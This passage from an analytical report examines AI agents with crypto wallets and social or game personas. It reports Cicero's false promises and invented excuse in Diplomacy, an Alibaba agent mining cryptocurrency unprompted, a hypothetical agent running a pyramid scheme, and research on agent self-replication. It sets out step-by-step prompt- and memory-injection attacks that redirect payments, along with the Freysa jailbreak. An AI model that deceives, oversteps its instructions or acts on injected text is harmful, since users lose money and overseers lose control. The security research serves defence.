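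Insiders can end the loop abruptly by selling, since people who got their tokens early and cheaply may hold far more than the pool can absorb. To see who had gained, Yu and colleagues reconstructed the profits and losses of 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of 11 projects on Solana. By the end of February 2026, these wallets had a combined net loss of $191.7 million, counting unsold tokens at current prices, and 62% had lost money. The top 1% of profitable wallets had made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of the gains. The researchers consider this consistent with early insiders and large investors taking most of the value, but the ledger doesn't show which wallets belong to insiders.

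Most people who lost money lost very little. The median result for holders of ai16z, the largest token in the study, was a loss of $3.93. For Aiccelerate DAO, the median loss was about $30 and the average more than $16,000, so a small number of large buyers had most of the losses. These figures are estimated from daily balances, so a gift or a transfer between someone's own wallets looks like a trade. Two of the three researchers work for Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investor, which makes their negative findings more credible but may also have encouraged their generous conclusion that the market is simply immature.

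Skilful trading could keep an agent funded after its followers lose interest, but there is little evidence that this happens. Only three of ten prominent projects traded with pooled funds. The elizaOS team told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The token of Axelrod, a trading agent on Virtuals, reached a peak market value of $22.7 million. The agent's treasury never held more than $2,244, so people who bought the token were paying for the story about the agent.

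### Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

Truth Terminal is the most famous example of the loop, but people did much of the work. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. In March 2024 he launched Infinite Backrooms, an endless conversation between two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. According to BeInCrypto, by June he had used the conversations to develop a new model that talked to people on X.

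The account had a few dozen followers at first, Burt Helm reported for The Information. That summer the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began following it and joking with it, then gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, say the money led to the bot's ambition to launch a token. In one post it proposed a token that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy. Users responded by replying to it as much as they could, according to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*, so the prospect of a token brought the account more engagement before one existed.

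An anonymous developer, not the bot, issued GOAT in October 2024 through pump.fun, a site where anyone can launch a token on Solana. Cryptocurrency users then persuaded the bot to share a wallet address and sent it nearly two million GOAT, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding*. The bot endorsed the token on X. About a week later GOAT had a market value of just under $300 million, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, and less than two weeks after the launch it had passed $800 million.

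The bot endorsed the token before it rose in value, but Andreessen had also shown public interest in the account by then, and the joke was already spreading by itself. With nothing to compare the token with, nobody can tell how much of the rise the bot's posts caused.

Ayrey also approved the model's posts before they appeared, according to Blockworks, which gave him more control than the popular version of the story suggests. The Blockworks writer guessed that he had also nudged the bot towards Andreessen. Horowitz and Andreessen call Truth Terminal an autonomous chatbot that generates its content independently. That may fairly describe the writing, but a person who can veto every post shares responsibility for what the bot endorses.

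BeInCrypto reports that GOAT lost half its value in one day when people suspected, partly because of a typing error, that a human was running the account. The price partly recovered after Ayrey explained how a model could have made the mistake. The token's value thus depended partly on who people believed was writing the posts, and buyers had no way to check.

The excitement over tokens also changed what the bot wrote. So many people were promoting coins to it that Ayrey said "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" and that he would have to rethink how it handled mentions. Strangers also sent more than 300 other tokens to its wallet, most of them with no real value. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard because people who looked up the bot's holdings would see those tokens. Senders could therefore use the bot's fame to promote their tokens without the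 bot posting anything.

Published estimates of the bot's wealth range from about half a million dollars to $40 million. The lower end is easy to check. A pump.fun token normally has a supply of one billion, so at a market value of $300 million, each GOAT was worth about 30 cents and the bot's two million were worth about $600,000. This fits the figure of more than $500,000 that Blockworks gave at the time. At a market value of $800 million, the same tokens were worth $1.6 million, so headlines about an AI millionaire were reasonable on paper. Together, Ayrey's 1.25 million GOAT and the bot's two million make up about 0.3% of the supply, which matches the combined share Blockworks reported.

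The $40 million figure in Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin* is much harder to believe. Two million GOAT would be worth that much only at $20 each, which would value the whole supply at $20 billion. If the figure has any basis, most of it must come from other tokens. But the quoted price of a token that strangers gave away as advertising is a poor guide to what the bot could have sold it for.

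On 30 November 2025, Yu and colleagues put the bot's holdings at $17,485. The rest may not have been lost, because Ayrey had planned to move the wallet to a different custodian. Truth Terminal was one of only two projects in their study whose token holders were still ahead in total. Its holders were up $24.1 million combined, but more than half of their wallets had lost money.

### aixbt's market commentary

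The agent aixbt is a better test of whether posts can move prices, because its main activity is commenting on tokens. It runs on Virtuals and has around 500,000 followers. According to ChainCatcher, it posts at about ten minutes past each hour and replies to more than 2,000 mentions a day. Yu and colleagues classify it as an adviser rather than a trader, and its wallet held only $3,393 in November 2025. But it has its own token, AIXBT, which gives buyers access to its analysis tools. A reputation for good tips can raise demand for that token even if the agent owns none of the other tokens it writes about.

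Informal counts of the agent's success differ. BeInCrypto reported that 48% of the tokens the agent promoted rose afterwards, with an average return of 19%. An analyst cited by DataScientest put its accuracy at about 31%. These figures mean little without a benchmark. If half of all comparable tokens rose over the same period, picking at random would have matched the 48%, and a 19% return may be ordinary in a boom.

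The individual success stories have the same problem. ChainCatcher credits an aixbt post with drawing the market's attention to the token PIPPIN, which then rose by more than 600%. But the token's founder had recently announced a new software framework, so buyers may have been reacting to that. According to CryptoRank, one trader who bought the new tokens aixbt mentioned made money on most of them in the short term, but the gains coincided with early rallies. aixbt searches social media for tokens that are attracting interest, so it may often report rises that have already begun.

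There appears to be no formal study of whether its posts moved prices. An event study could help to answer this by comparing returns around each post with those of similar tokens. The closest evidence comes from the stock market. *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined AI-written posts on two sites from 2022 to 2024. On Seeking Alpha, which selects what it publishes, these posts helped prices to reflect information about companies. On the Reddit forum r/WallStreetBets, they appeared when small investors were buying heavily, provoked more discussion and amplified trading unrelated to information. Token traders on X are probably more like r/WallStreetBets than Seeking Alpha, although the study covered AI-written text in general, not agents with wallets.

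aixbt couldn't sustain the price of its own token, AIXBT, whatever its effect on other tokens. In July 2026, CoinGecko listed AIXBT at about 1.2 cents, 98.7% below its peak of 94 cents.

### From four properties of blockchains to three kinds of harm

People were talking up tokens and selling to their followers long before AI agents existed. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that agents with wallets nevertheless create new kinds of harm. Their argument starts from four properties of blockchains:

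- Sovereignty: no bank stands between the holder of a key and the network, so there is generally nobody who can freeze an account or stop a payment.
- Immutability: once the network has accepted a payment or a smart contract, nobody can normally reverse or delete it.
- Pseudonymity: the ledger shows addresses, not names.
- Trustless transactions: a smart contract pays out automatically when its conditions are met, so strangers can do business without trusting each other.

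Marino and Juels give the example of an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency however it sees fit. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

The first harm, which they call autonomy, follows from sovereignty and immutability. Nobody can remove the contract, so it may keep taking money from victims after the agent has stopped running. The second, anonymity, follows from pseudonymity. Investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent was responsible. The third, automaticity, follows from trustless transactions. The agent can use its profits to hire people through another smart contract, and because payment is guaranteed, they may accept the job without knowing or caring that the employer is a program.

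Marino and Juels concede that blockchains have points of control where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An exchange can demand identification and turn a customer away. A company that holds customers' keys can block a withdrawal. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can freeze them. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that Circle and Tether freeze their dollar stablecoins in sanctions cases.

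This concession applies to much of the loop between posts and prices. If the dollars in the FROG pool are a stablecoin, the issuer can freeze the agent's $6,792 after the sale. To spend the money with a company that accepts only ordinary currency, the agent needs an exchange or some other intermediary. Even payment systems designed for agents depend on stablecoins. Allen and colleagues say people overwhelmingly use stablecoins with x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services.

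Marino and Juels reply that an agent could use exchanges with weak identity checks, choose a less strict stablecoin, or send its money through a mixer, a service that hides where payments come from. They also note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them. This is a good reply where determined criminals are involved, but it means that the agent must learn to evade controls, or have an operator who does, so a wallet alone isn't enough to make it unstoppable. The weakness that matters more to the agent's followers is that freezing its money doesn't undo their purchases, and by then they may already have lost their own money.

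When an agent's public persona advertises its wallet, its trades are almost entirely visible, which is how Yu and colleagues could study the treasuries. However, they could not establish whether the program or a person had initiated a transaction. An operator can therefore take the profits from a trade and blame the software, or place the trade by hand and credit the software with it.

Exchanges and issuers have the least influence over automaticity, at least when a contract pays in a currency that has no issuer. It is also the most speculative of the three harms. The contract needs reliable confirmation that the job has been done, and the examples that Marino and Juels give, such as bounties for crimes, are hypothetical. Their paper does begin with real incidents, including a mistaken transfer by an agent called Lobstar Wilde, a theft from aixbt, and an agent at Alibaba that began mining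 cryptocurrency without instructions, but in none of them did people try and fail to stop an agent.

Marino and Juels anticipate the objection that blockchains already enable these harms, whether or not AI agents are involved. They answer that agents can operate at great scale, make mistakes, and pursue money as a step towards other goals. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a wallet makes an agent's errors and frauds harder to reverse. Whether the harms are new in kind depends largely on whether an agent can keep operating without its operator.

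### Unstoppable autonomous agents

Allen and colleagues examine that possibility in their review for IC3, an academic consortium that studies cryptocurrencies and smart contracts. IC3 published the review in June 2026 and revised it in August. Juels was one of its two editors, so it is not an independent check on his earlier argument.

The review defines an unstoppable autonomous agent as one that nobody can shut down. Such an agent may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone might release one deliberately, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its restrictions and copy itself elsewhere.

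Allen and colleagues judge that some of the necessary abilities exist but that no agent has all of them. In earlier experiments, models created a working copy of themselves on the same machine. They could also carry out many of the steps in spreading to outside computers, such as renting a server from a cloud provider, but they could not complete the process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. The review concludes that replication onto external infrastructure "remains out of reach".

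That conclusion is too strong if "out of reach" is meant as a general statement. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models with freely available weights completed the full process against simple test targets, and that the leading companies' models did so more often. Those targets were far easier to attack than well-defended computers. The paper also notes that current systems may not have any lasting motivation to replicate, and that a runaway copy of a top model might need specialised hardware. The review cites a doubling time of about seven months, measured since 2019, for the length of tasks that agents can complete, whereas the 2026 paper puts it at roughly four.

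Researchers disagree about how much a wallet adds to an AI agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that systems which can acquire, manage and spend their own resources are a new class of AI. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026), the IC3 review treats a wallet as a form of automation that lets a program pay without asking for approval each time, but the program still depends on people and infrastructure. An ordinary payment account could do the same.

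The sceptical view fits the agents in this section better. Ayrey could refuse to approve Truth Terminal's posts. A typical elizaOS agent needs a server, a model and accounts on other companies' platforms, and whoever controls one of these can interrupt the agent without touching the blockchain. Developers can remove some of these dependencies. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between elizaOS and Oasis, a blockchain network, that lets agents run on decentralised machines with protected hardware. An agent running a freely available model there would be harder to switch off. But if it depended on proceeds from its own token, it would still need an audience, and X could suspend the account that attracted buyers.

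## What agents can do in game worlds

An agent that lost its X account could still look for an audience in a game, which would offer it several things that feeds and chats mostly lack. Players spend hours on a shared activity, so they get to know a character by what it does as well as what it writes. Many games allow private conversation and reward alliances, which gives strangers a practical reason to trust one another. An agent can also give players virtual goods, such as weapons or costumes, which they can sometimes sell for money.

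Roblox, where users play games other users made, shows how large the audience can be. Its players spend 13 billion hours a month in games, according to GamesRadar, and the company uses data from that play to train AI-driven characters. Some players are very young. One Roblox game for ages four and up has had more than 70 million visits since 2022, according to Sesame Workshop's announcement *Sesame Street*, although visits don't show how many different children played.

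### Cicero's negotiations in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for regions called supply centres. They negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their moves at once. Nothing binds them to their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program Meta built to play the game in ordinary English.

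Cicero had a planner and a language model. The planner predicted the other players' moves by assuming that each player *i* chooses a strategy π*ᵢ* to maximise

U*ᵢ* = u*ᵢ*(π*ᵢ*, π₋*ᵢ*) − λ · D(π*ᵢ* ‖ τ*ᵢ*)

Here u*ᵢ* is the expected value of the strategy, given what everyone else does (π₋*ᵢ*). The strategy τ*ᵢ* is what people typically do after the same conversation, D measures how far the player departs from it, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. Cicero gave less weight to a promise if the speaker would gain by breaking it, but had no separate component for detecting lies in incoming messages.

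The planner then chose a move for Cicero and a move for the player Cicero was talking to. For the other player, it picked the move that was best for Cicero among those the player was likely to make. The language model received this pair of moves, called an intent, and wrote a message to match. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, for example, the message might ask for support there. Filters removed nonsense, messages that contradicted the intent, and messages that would hurt Cicero's position, such as a warning to the target of an attack. The planner updated the intent whenever Cicero sent or received a message.

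Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the opponents that these games included an AI. In a chat after a game, one player said they suspected one was playing.

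### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues read its game transcripts and disagreed in *AI Deception* (2023). They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. Under that definition, a program can deceive without having beliefs or intentions of its own.

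In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help England if anyone invaded there. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had made the plan with Germany before it made the promise to England, so a change of mind can't explain the promise. In another game, a player asked Cicero where it had been during a ten-minute technical failure, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

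Cicero's design allowed false promises even though every message followed an intent. The planner chose only the moves for the current turn. A model that imitated human players supplied the intent for later turns, so a promise about the future could reflect what people often say rather than what Cicero was going to do.

Cicero also gave little weight to its own conversations when it chose its final move. To each move's expected value, it added λ times the logarithm of the probability that a person would make that move after the same conversation, and λ was only 0.003. Suppose people keep a certain agreement 90% of the time and launch a particular attack 0.1% of the time. The penalty for attacking rather than keeping the agreement is then 0.003 × ln(0.9/0.001), or about 0.02. If the planner measures value as a share of the total score, Cicero would break the agreement for an expected gain of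 just over two percentage points.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games with Cicero and people who knew that a bot was playing. Cicero won 20. The researchers recorded each player's planned moves before the negotiations. They counted a broken commitment when a player promised a move and didn't make it, and a successful persuasion when a player made a suggested move that they had not planned.

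| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People broke commitments more often than Cicero did, but they thought 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. The figures for broken commitments are rough because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and it could not detect a false offer of a general alliance.

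Calling Cicero "largely honest" is therefore defensible if the comparison is with human Diplomacy players. Park and colleagues quote one of its developers making the stronger claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab, which is not defensible.

Cicero's victories are weak evidence of how persuasive it was. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres to a player's result, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Players who knew about the bot also became fairly good at spotting it. But Cicero's language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The later models in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials persuaded people better than elite debaters did, so a current agent might well do better than Cicero in the same negotiations.

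### Roles, taxes and a religion in Project Sid

Cicero dealt with six other players at a time. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) put much larger groups of agents into Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and build. Its results on culture and religion come from a single run with 500 agents. The developers, from the company Altera, also ran simulations with more than 1,000 agents, but these overloaded the server and some agents stopped responding.

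In one experiment, developers studied the roles that agents took on in villages of 30 over 20 minutes. All the agents had the same personality and the same instruction to create an efficient village, and knew from the start where to find the farmland, the mine and the forest. Every few seconds, each agent set itself a new goal after considering what the others were doing. Some ended up farming and others mining, guarding or exploring, and most kept to their roles. When the developers removed the part of the software that tracked other agents, the roles became alike and did not last. Nobody assigned the roles, but the instruction influenced which ones appeared. "Strategists" appeared only in villages told instead to build a military society, and "curators" only in villages told to be artistic.

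The religion was more heavily scripted. The developers made 20 of the 500 agents priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose deity is the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and gave them a strong drive to convert others. They counted an agent as a direct convert if it ever said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours.

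This measure shows that the vocabulary spread, but not that the agents adopted the religion. An agent that mocked the Spaghetti Monster would count as a convert. Agents could also move up the scale but never down, so the number of converts could not fall even if every agent lost interest.

An experiment with taxes gives better evidence of influence because it measured what agents did. The rules required 25 agents to put 20% of their goods into a community chest, and on average they did. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxes, and the 25 then voted on changes to the rules. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the vote cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and average contributions fell to 9%. When the developers kept the old rules in force regardless of the vote, contributions hardly changed. The campaigners therefore changed behaviour by getting the rule changed, not by persuading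 individual agents to ignore it.

The developers supplied the voting system, the first tax law and the campaigners. They also acknowledge that the models were trained on human writing about democracy and money, so the simulations can't show how a society would invent them. All the voters and converts were agents, and people might have responded quite differently.

### Game-playing agents in 2025 and 2026

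Ahn and colleagues designed their software partly to prevent a common failure of language-model agents. For example, one agent might promise another a pickaxe but leave without handing it over, and the second would then try to mine with a tool it didn't have. Two years later, four Google DeepMind agents cooperated in Minecraft for more than a day. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave them one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, and let them divide the work.

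Each agent controlled its player by writing short programs and talked to the others in the game's chat. After ten minutes, one agent proposed a set of roles, another replied with a different plan, and they soon settled into separate jobs. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having run 2,783 programs and died 605 times. They also caught some of each other's mistakes. One agent burned to death and, a second later, reported that it was bringing back a vital ingredient. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

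This was a single run on the Easy setting, and the software gave the agents exact information about their surroundings, including blocks hidden behind rock. Faldor and colleagues mention two hobby projects that had recently reported killing the dragon too, one with Claude Opus 5 and 37 ready-made tools, the other in a fixed world on the Peaceful setting. They consider it much harder to play from the screen image with a keyboard and mouse, as Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) does across many 3D games. But an agent that can do this could in principle join games that offer no interface for bots.

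At introductory list prices, model use for the four players cost about $520 up to the win, or roughly $4.80 per agent per hour of play. At that rate, keeping thousands of people company individually would be expensive, though an agent that mostly chatted would probably cost less.

### Virtuals agents in Roblox

Virtuals, the platform where creators issue tokens for their agents, tried out its software in Roblox. Virtuals' *GAME* describes Project Westworld, a Wild West town with ten agents, each with its own personality and goals. A human player has to work out which agent is the Bandit and persuade the others to capture him. The agents could plan, use objects and remember past conversations. Virtuals reports that the agents made the stories more varied but gives no measurements. The post also doesn't describe any link between these characters and accounts on other platforms.

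The company's interest in other channels was commercial. It told Cerebral Valley that it chose Roblox over Minecraft because Roblox was "closer to monetization". In Analyse Asia's *Virtuals Protocol and the intersection of Agentic AI & Web3*, the company's co-founder Jansen Teng says that AI influencers, which he mentions separately from the Roblox characters, were earning $5,000 to $10,000 a month on TikTok.

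CoinMarketCap's *What Is Virtuals Protocol* goes further and claims that an agent can use anything a Roblox player teaches it when it talks to people on Telegram or appears on TikTok. Shared memory makes this possible, but the article names no agent that has done it. The company's self-description in CypherHunter's *Virtuals Protocol* gives the example of an influencer who is also a game character, but the example is hypothetical and begins with the word "Imagine". The Westworld agents are therefore evidence that characters can act inside one game, while a character with a single memory across Roblox, Telegram and TikTok remains a marketing claim.

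### Freysa and its prize money

Freysa combined a game, a wallet and a social media account, with real money at stake. Its developers launched it on 22 November 2024 with an instruction never to transfer its funds, and anyone could pay to send it a message trying to persuade it to do so. According to Bitcoinist, 70% of each fee went into the prize and 30% to the developers, and the price of a message rose as the prize grew.

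The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the 482nd message won the challenge, after attempts by 195 players. The winner misled the model about the purpose of its payment function, so it approved a payout while treating the money as incoming. A commentator in PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say* describes the trick only as telling the model to ignore its instructions, which omits the more important deception about the payment function.

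The prize was $47,316 and the last message cost $449, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. Freysa then conceded defeat on X. If the whole prize came from fees, players spent about $67,600 and the developers kept about $20,300.

*AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes the payout as harm to property. This is a strange classification, because the developers had offered the money as a prize for persuading the agent to transfer it. The game shows that an agent can refuse 481 times and still give away the whole prize pool on the next attempt. The winner used the game's own message box and the post on X came afterwards, so this is not an example of influence spreading between platforms.

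### Recruiting players for a campaign elsewhere

None of these projects documents an agent using a game to change what people believed or did on another platform. Cicero negotiated with people, but only about the game. The agents in Project Sid spread words and changed a rule among themselves, and the Minecraft team cooperated for a day without any human players.

In such a campaign, the agent that owns FROG could host a treasure hunt, play alongside the same people every evening, and give a rare sword to anyone who joined its Telegram group, where it would recommend the token. People already use games to promote things outside them. In 2025, European broadcasters built a Eurovision game in Roblox that drew more than 800,000 users in about five weeks, according to the EBU's *Eurovision Song Contest on Roblox*. The EBU says it hopes to reach a mainly Gen Z audience. But the figures cover visits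 to the game and don't show how many players watched the contest because of it, and the EBU mentions no AI agent.

Some risks would be particular to games. Bluffing is part of Diplomacy and Westworld, so an operator can't simply forbid an agent to mislead players. A player may also not notice when a false claim concerns real money instead of the game. A teammate's advice may persuade a player more than a stranger's post would, although none of the persuasion trials described earlier tested this. Hackenburg and colleagues' trials of political persuasion recruited adults, so their results can't show how a child would respond to a character that has helped them play for weeks. Outsiders would also have trouble investigating, because they can collect public posts on X but may need the game company's records to see what an agent told a player in private.

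## How an attack or error in one channel reaches the others

An agent that keeps a player company in a game may also answer strangers on Discord and pay people from a wallet. If it has one memory and one wallet for all of this, an attacker may be able to influence its payments by writing to it in another channel, without access to the one where the money moves.

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of fooling a persona through X, where the operator has added safeguards, a 10% chance through Telegram and a 30% chance through an open Discord server. If a separate agent runs each account and only the one on X can pay, the chance of losing money is 2%. If the accounts share a memory and a wallet, and one success anywhere is enough, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts works is:

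1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 38%

Perfect protection on X would reduce this only to 37%, because the attacker can still use Discord. Real attacks are harder, since false text from Discord must also stay in memory, come up at the right moment and change what the model does.

### Where false text enters

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, describe everything that the model has in front of it when it chooses an action as its context:

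c = (p, d, k, h)

The model chooses its action from four inputs together. The prompt p is what the user has just asked, and the outside data d includes web pages, prices and other people's posts. The fixed knowledge k comes from sources such as the character file, and the history h holds past messages and actions. An attacker who can change one of these inputs may be able to change the action.

- An attacker can put a malicious instruction in p by writing to the agent directly, or in d by leaving it in something that the agent will read. Both are forms of prompt injection. In the second, the agent obeys text that it should have treated as data.
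- False text in h is memory injection. Someone with access to the database can write it there, but an ordinary user may only need to send a message that the runtime stores.
- Patlan and colleagues don't count k among their three types of attack, but they mention a hack of Virtuals in which attackers changed character files to promote fraudulent tokens.

The formula has no term for the platform, so once the runtime adds a Discord message to the history h, the message is also part of the agent's history on X. It can also affect many requests from different users, whereas an instruction in the prompt p normally affects only the request that contains it.

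False text can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. Patlan and colleagues describe how someone could use fake accounts on X or Discord to create excitement about a token, wait for an agent that trades on public sentiment to buy it, and then sell. Warning the agent to treat posts as data wouldn't help, because it would already be doing that and the data would be wrong. The FROG rumour could do the same damage even if the person who posted it believed it.

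### From a Discord message to a payment on X

Patlan and colleagues first tried a simple attack on an elizaOS agent they had given an X account and a wallet on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose coins are worthless. They asked for 0.001 ether (Ethereum's currency) in a reply on X, and the agent sent it. When they repeated the attack on the real Ethereum network, the agent sent about two dollars' worth of real ether.

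They then marked text from X as untrusted data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, which stopped this attack. But the defence failed if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. With that payment in the history, a malicious request on X looked like another genuine request, and none of the prompt-based defences they tried could block it.

The attack from Discord to X went as follows:

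1. The attacker sent the agent a long message on Discord. It contained a false record of earlier exchanges about payments and ended with a harmless question about flowers.
2. The agent answered the question about flowers and ignored the rest, so nobody watching its replies would have seen a problem.
3. The runtime stored the whole message, including the false record.
4. Later, a different user asked the agent on X to send ether to an address.
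5. The runtime retrieved the false record as part of the history, and the model replaced the user's address with the attacker's.
6. The wallet code signed and sent the payment.

This payment used worthless Sepolia coins. The only real money that the researchers moved was in the simpler attack through a reply on X.

The test shows that the attack is possible but doesn't show how often it would succeed. It used elizaOS as it was in early 2025, which, according to Patlan and colleagues, kept one history for all users and apps and regularly included it in the model's input. According to the documentation described earlier, elizaOS separates recent messages by room, but searches can still cross rooms unless the developer restricts them. Whether the same attack would work on a current elizaOS agent therefore depends largely on how its developer has set up the memory.

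The researchers also tested what an attacker with access to the database could do. They wrote a false instruction into the memory of an agent that makes transfers on Cosmos, a group of linked blockchains. When the agent then received a genuine transfer request, it sent test coins to the wrong address. This attack is harder to carry out than one made through a Discord message, but many elizaOS agents keep their data with online storage services, so a weak password or a misconfigured account could be enough to let an attacker in.

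### How often the attacks succeed

To measure success rates, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark called CrAIBench. It has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking the price of ether and then placing an order that follows the trend. They combined these with 564 injections that tried to change details such as the recipient of a payment, the token in a trade or a vote. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

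In the prompt-injection tests, the malicious text was in the data that tools returned. In the memory tests, the same core text appeared under a neutral line saying that it came from the agent's past plans and actions. The researchers repeated everything with three system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task: a default one, one with security warnings, and one that told the agent to get the user's confirmation before any transaction. Pooling their results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models, gives these figures:

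| System prompt | Tasks completed when there was no attack | Successful prompt injections | Successful memory injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 93% | 1.8% | 75% |
| Security warnings | 93% | 1.2% | 51% |
| Confirmation required | 75% | 1.1% | 40% |

Memory injection succeeded 55.1% of the time and prompt injection 1.4%, averaged over the three prompts. The model had become good at ignoring instructions in a web page or file, but it often followed nearly the same words when they seemed to come from its own earlier activity.

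Requiring confirmation helped most, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed from 90% with the default prompt to 19%, probably because nobody in the test was there to confirm.

The researchers put the false memory straight into the model's input, so the 55.1% applies only once the runtime has stored the memory and retrieved it at the right time. It is not the chance that an attack like the one on Discord succeeds.

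Fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples, worked much better than warnings. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with added memory attacks and 3,000 harmless requests. This cut the success rate of 121 memory injections from 85.1% to 1.7%, or two attacks, and the model became slightly better at ordinary tasks. But all 31 tasks in the test were single-step, and the model had trained on the same general kind of attack. False text has more chances to interfere when an agent takes several steps, such as reading a file, checking a price and then trading. An attacker who knows about the training can also try a different kind of attack.

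### Memory attacks on the models of 2026

All four models in CrAIBench date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models still act on false memories, and researchers have begun to measure the steps that CrAIBench took for granted. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, break an attack down like this:

chance of success = chance that the agent stores the false memory × chance that it retrieves it × chance that it then acts on it

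The researchers hid instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings, and asked AI assistants to process the documents. The instructions were meant to make the assistant save a false statement about its user, for example that the user always wants files sent to a certain address. The attacker had no access to the assistant's memory and took no part in later conversations. The researchers used a simulated environment built with OpenClaw to test whether false memories changed what an agent did. The table shows their results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, in cases where the user's later request was on a related topic.

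| Model | Stored the false memory | Retrieved it, once stored | Acted on it, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89% | 95% | 80% |

Multiplying across a row gives only a rough estimate, because the researchers tested storage separately from the later steps. When they combined the steps, between 3% and 66% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, but at most 5% did if the later request was unrelated to the false memory. A false memory about payments may therefore do nothing until somebody asks for a payment weeks later.

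Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best almost entirely because it rarely stored the false memory. Once the memory was stored and retrieved, even this model acted on it more often than not. The difference in storage comes partly from the models' training and partly from the software around them. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tools of a rival's assistant.

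Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of these attacks by hand in the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 planted the memory in each product. They had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so 24 out of 25 isn't a success rate for attacks in general.

Some defences stopped nearly all attacks until the attacker adapted. With the researchers' best set of warnings, Kimi K2.6 stored 2.5% of the false memories meant to change its actions. When the researchers let the attacker refine its text against those warnings, Kimi stored 37.5%. Claude and Gemini stored none in either case.

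An assistant that reads documents for one person is quite different from a persona with accounts on several platforms. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to the second. The researchers gave agents a series of tasks in banking, travel, office work and the workplace chat app Slack. Each area had its own data and tools, but all shared one memory. The researchers added malicious text to a single tool result and watched what the agent did in later sessions.

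When all the tasks came from the same area, one malicious result changed the behaviour of an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems it used. After the researchers tuned the text to each system, the range was 30% to 71%. When the tasks came from all four areas, the attacker's instruction also spread through shared memory and affected work outside its intended area in four of the five systems, though less often than inside it.

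How often malicious text is stored and later retrieved depends heavily on the memory system. Graphiti stored the text in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, because its searches return short facts about how things are related instead of whole conversations. Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts before saving them, stored it in only 61% of runs.

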